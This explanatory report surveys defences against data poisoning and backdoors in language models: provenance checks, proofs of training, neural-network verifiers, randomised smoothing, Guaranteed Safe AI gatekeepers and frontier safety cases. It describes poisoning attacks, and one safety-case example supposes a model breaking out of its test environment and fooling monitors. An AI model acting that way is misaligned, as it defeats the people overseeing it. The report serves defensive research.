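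### Checking who supplies the data

Even a trustworthy trainer needs protection against fake accounts, which can push the share of bad contributors past what any guarantee allows. Proof of personhood provides this protection by giving each person one credential. An issuer might check an identity document, scan an iris or meet the person face to face. The person can then use the credential to open one account, ideally without revealing who they are.

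Suppose a platform has 9 million genuine users and an attacker runs a million fake accounts, or 10 per cent of the total. If every account needs a credential, the attacker has to persuade or pay a million people to lend theirs. Paying them $10 each would cost $10 million, whereas fake accounts cost very little. The scheme makes large attacks expensive, but real people can still lie, and a dishonest issuer can give credentials to people who don't exist.

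Proof of personhood alone does little against backdoors, because one person can write all 250 documents that were enough to plant one in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Each person's contribution must also be limited. If nobody can supply more than ten documents, the same attack takes 25 people. A developer who uses Deep Partition Aggregation could also put all of a person's documents in the same partition, so that each certificate would be measured in hostile people instead of documents.

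Vetting organisations is more practical than vetting everyone on the web. A publisher or hospital can sign the data it supplies, and the trainer can commit to a dataset in which an approved source has signed every item. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* links its proofs of training to records of this kind. Hashes recorded when the data were collected also stop attacks through expired web domains, because the trainer can discard any page that no longer matches its hash.

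A signature identifies who supplied the data but doesn't show that the data are accurate. A hospital may sign records that contain mistakes, and an attacker who breaks into a publisher's system can get poisoned articles signed along with the rest. Strict vetting also excludes people not backed by an approved organisation, who may be the only ones writing in a language with few speakers or about an obscure chemical.

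### An accurate record of bad data

If the trainer proves every step and the client supplies the random numbers, the client knows that the agreed procedure, run on the committed dataset, produced the model's parameters. The trainer can then no longer add a backdoor outside that procedure. But if the dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a model trained exactly as agreed will still learn from them. Every hash will match, and an auditor who repeats the run will get identical parameters, including the backdoor.

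Once somebody discovers the trigger, investigators can search the committed dataset for it and see who signed the documents that contain it. The trainer can't replace the dataset with a cleaner one without being detected. But finding the trigger takes evidence about how the finished model behaves, which a proof of training does not supply.

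## Proving properties of the finished model

A proof about the finished model's behavior would hold whether its parameters came from honest workers, poisoned documents or a dishonest trainer. Undetectable backdoors show that no fast method can produce such a proof for every network. A slow method might, and a fast one might work on many networks people use.

### Checking every allowed input

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property the outputs should have. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every allowed input or to find an input that violates it. A common property is that a picture keeps its label when each colour value changes by up to one brightness level out of 255. A small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even if values change only by whole levels, there are 3³⁰⁷² versions to check, a number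 with more than 1,400 digits.

Much of this research concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any given set of units receiving positive numbers, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ such sets, or about 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether some input makes the model violate a given property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

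The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle has variables that are each 0 or 1, and one condition is "a or b or not c". The expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and it equals 1 in every other case. Adding up such expressions gives the number of conditions that an input meets. The inputs must also be whole numbers, which can be checked with a − ReLU(2a − 1), since it is zero only when a is 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input meets every condition is then the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

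NP-completeness describes the hardest cases. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper bounds gives 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem in two. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. In a large network the verifier may have to keep splitting, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

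*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a violation. The table shows some of the tool's results.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
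| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming predictions | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard these networks are to verify. The image generators are by far the largest in the table, but only five of their inputs vary. The classifiers in the last row are much smaller but were harder to verify, partly because the team that proposed these problems had removed the problems that a simple method could prove.

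The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Llama 3 405B has about 3,000 times as many. Language models also use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The competition's image-classifying transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

One set of tests bears on whether size itself makes a network harder to verify. A researcher trained a network to classify small images correctly despite changes of up to two brightness levels, then trained a wider version. The wider network was more accurate (85.4 per cent, compared with 83.5), but the share of images with a correct and proven answer fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the images for the wider network and 6.6 per cent for the narrower one. If all of these unfinished cases were in fact robust,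 the wider network's share would be slightly higher, at 74.6 per cent compared with 72.6. The wider network may therefore be harder to verify without being more fragile.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid example. Many of the tools' methods assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

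### Randomised smoothing

A network with billions of parameters is far beyond these tools, but one kind of certificate doesn't require looking inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier with a vote over noisy copies of its input:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value of the input, and run the classifier on the result.
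2. Do this for a small batch of noisy copies and pick the most common answer.
3. Do it again for a much larger batch, such as 100,000 copies, and count how often that answer comes up.
4. From the count, calculate a number p such that the answer's true probability is at least p with 99.9 per cent confidence.

If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance

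R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the answer "cat" has a p of 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. With a p of 0.99 it would be 1.16.

The formula comes from the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that label 90 per cent of the noisy copies "cat". This classifier labels everything on one side of a flat boundary "cat" and everything on the other side "dog". For 90 per cent of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, the picture must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker who moves the picture that far towards the boundary puts it on the boundary, where half of the copies are labelled "cat" and half "dog". To fool any other classifier that meets the 90 per cent condition, the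 attacker has to move the picture at least as far.

This argument does not depend on the number of parameters, so it applies to any classifier that is practical to run 100,000 times for each answer. Cohen and colleagues obtained answers that were correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate than the original on clean pictures. Its radius R is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, and raising σ to enlarge it eventually obscures the picture with noise. Unlike the voting certificates against poisoning, this certificate doesn't limit how much bad training data have already affected the model.

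### Inputs with many values

When each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range. But an ImageNet picture typically enters a classifier as 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 0.5/√150,528, or 0.0013, which is a third of one brightness level. For a picture with 3,072 values, the same radius lets the attacker change each by 2.3 levels.

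Theorems from 2020 show that a better choice of noise can't remove this problem. Let D be the number of input values, and measure a change δ by

(|δ₁|^q + … + |δ_D|^q)^(1/q).

The ℓq distance is ordinary distance when q = 2, and as q grows it approaches the largest change to any single value. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each value. It proves that, for q above 2 and a fixed noise level, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/D^(1/2 − 1/q), where D is the number of values in the input. At q = 2 the exponent is zero, so the bound does not shrink as D grows. For the largest single change the exponent is one half, so the bound for a picture with 100 times as many values is a tenth as large.

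Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Protecting every value in an image against a change of fixed size requires noise that grows in proportion to √D, where D is the number of values. In a large enough image, this noise leaves little of the picture visible.

D is the dimension of the input, not the number of parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters that reads 3,072 values faces the same limit as a tiny model with the same number of inputs. The limit is also less severe for larger pictures because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, they tolerate more noise. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples D, which doubles √D. But averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double too, and the protection for each value stays the same. This works only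 if the classifier doesn't need the finer detail that the averaging removes.

### How many parameters smoothness takes

Extra parameters may even make a model more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting them. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If a classifier's score is 0.5 above the level at which the label changes, no input change smaller than 0.5/L can alter the label. This limit is 0.05 when L is 10 and 0.5 when L is 1.

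If a model with d parameters fits N noisy examples of D values each, L must be at least of order √(ND/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. About N parameters are generally enough to fit the examples, but keeping L near 1 takes about N × D. For 1,000 examples of 100 values each, a network with 1,000 parameters has an L of at least about 10, and L can be as low as 1 only if the network has about 100,000 parameters.

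A rough derivation uses labels that are pure noise, each +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all typical inputs. If inputs have a length of about 1, the chance that the function differs from its average by 1 or more is at most about e^(−cD/L²), where c is a constant. This is the "isoperimetry" of the title, and it holds, for example, for random points on a sphere.
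2. Wherever the average lies, it is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, and about half of the examples have that label. To fit them, the function must depart from its average on N/2 independent examples. The chance of this is at most about e^(−cND/(2L²)).
3. If each parameter can take K distinguishable values, a network with d parameters can represent at most K^d functions, which is e^(d ln K).
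4. If the number of functions multiplied by the chance is far below 1, almost certainly none of them fits. A fit therefore requires d ln K to be at least about cND/(2L²), so L must be at least about √(cND/(2d ln K)).

The full proof covers labels that mix signal with noise. The bound applies to any model that fits these labels more closely than it could by predicting the signal alone.

ImageNet has about 14 million pictures of roughly 200,000 values each, so N × D is about 3 trillion. Bubeck and Sellke expect the effective number of dimensions to be much lower, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and their speculative estimate is 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The network that Cohen and colleagues smoothed has about 25 million.

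This result counts against any general claim that size harms safety, because a small network that memorises noisy data has to be fragile. But although smoothness requires N × D parameters, a network of that size can still have an L of 1,000 if training finds a rough function where a smooth one exists. A smooth network can also fit poisoned labels just as well as honest ones. The assumption that the network memorises noisy data may not hold for large language models, which can store only a small part of their training text and so can't fit all of its noise. The 2022 argument concerns bad contributors during training, while the Bubeck–Sellke law concerns changes to the input afterwards, so a large model could be more vulnerable to bad contributors but less vulnerable to altered inputs.

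### Guaranteed Safe AI

A certificate that an answer won't change doesn't show that the answer is harmless. To prove that, someone would first have to define harm mathematically. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general approach with three parts:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
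- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
- A verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose a neural network controls the drain valve of a 100-litre tank and makes one decision a minute. In the world model, between 0 and 3 litres flow in each minute and a fully open valve drains 5. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A simple program, often called a gatekeeper, lets the network control the valve while the tank holds 90 litres or less and opens the valve fully above that. From 90 litres, the level can reach at most 93 before the next decision, and above 90 it falls by at least 2 litres a minute. A tank that starts below 90 litres therefore never holds more than 93. The proof doesn't depend on what the network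 does, so it would hold even for a network with a trillion parameters and a backdoor.

The guarantee fails if a storm brings in 6 litres a minute or somebody jams the valve. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this gap between a model and the world is widest for the threats people fear most. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful, researchers would need to predict what any sequence does in a human body. They don't have a model that good or the precise measurements it would need, and Dickson doubts that AI will supply them soon enough to help. A proof about a physical machine also holds only while the machine matches its description, so someone has to keep inspecting it.

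Proponents answer that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. If the designers of the tank allow for an inflow of 10 litres a minute, the proof fails, and they know to fit a bigger valve before anything overflows. Ammann's programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) calls for models that can represent uncertainty too deep to express as a single probability, and for monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. Caution can also remove the need to predict effects. A synthesiser that makes only sequences from an approved list needs no model of the human body, although it would also reject many useful sequences. These arguments are convincing for machines with a few well-understood controls, but much less so for a chatbot, because its output affects the world through what its readers decide to do.

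In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to looking for safety in the model at all. Their main example is a phishing email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The text is the same as in an ordinary email, and the harm lies in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless for honest work. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

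Guaranteed Safe AI, which the essay doesn't discuss, meets part of the objection because its proofs cover a system in a stated environment. In cases of misuse, though, the attacker is the one who knows the environment. A gatekeeper that sees only the text of the email has no more information than the model, and the attacker can use a model without a gatekeeper.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

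To address that last problem, Dalrymple's original plan for Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), included building a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind verified gatekeepers. In the programme's new thesis of May 2026, its current director, Ammann, judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme is shifting towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has also moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for proofs, because AI progressed faster than the programme's planners had expected. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

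With this change, the programme mostly aims to prove properties of what AI systems produce. Suppose an AI system writes a program along with a proof that the program never reads memory it shouldn't. If a small, trusted checker confirms the proof, the guarantee holds even if the AI system had a backdoor. People still have to check that the specification matches what they want, and Ammann expects this check to become the critical part of the work as AI takes over the search for proofs.

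Some of the systems the programme has in mind, such as controllers for power grids, do contain neural networks. Ammann accepts that a direct proof about these may be infeasible and proposes neural certificates instead. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system returns to its stable state, as the water level in the tank does when it is above 90 litres. Finding such a function can be very hard, so a second network learns one, and the verifier only has to check that it falls everywhere it should. VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 problems of this kind for a simulated drone, with a network of 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and one other tool solved all 80, while no other tool solved more than nine.

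### Safety cases

For the largest models, developers have begun to work towards a weaker standard than proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

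A safety case, like a proof, can give a probability of harm. Suppose a developer argues that a model in training would cause harm only if it tried to break out of its test environment (a 1 per cent chance), the barriers failed (1 per cent) and the monitors missed it (10 per cent). Multiplying these gives a one in 100,000 chance of harm, but this is valid only if the three events are independent. If a model clever enough to get through the barriers can always fool the monitors as well, the chance is one in 10,000. In a proof, independence would be an explicit assumption, whereas in a safety case the developer has to support it with evidence, such as attempts to defeat both protections at once, and a reviewer has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

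OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

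OpenAI's guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring what they do. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should repeatedly attack their own test environments and keep records that agents can't alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how models are used afterwards. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should review each case, any of whom should be able to veto the run. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

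The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), was unsure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would greatly improve on current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

Most of the evidence these guidelines require is about people and procedures, and no theorem could supply it. But where the question is narrow enough, a proof can replace the weakest parts of a safety case. For example, a developer could prove that the software around a test environment never forwards a message to an outside address. Reviewers would then only need to check whether the hardware runs that software and whether the model has any other way out of the environment.
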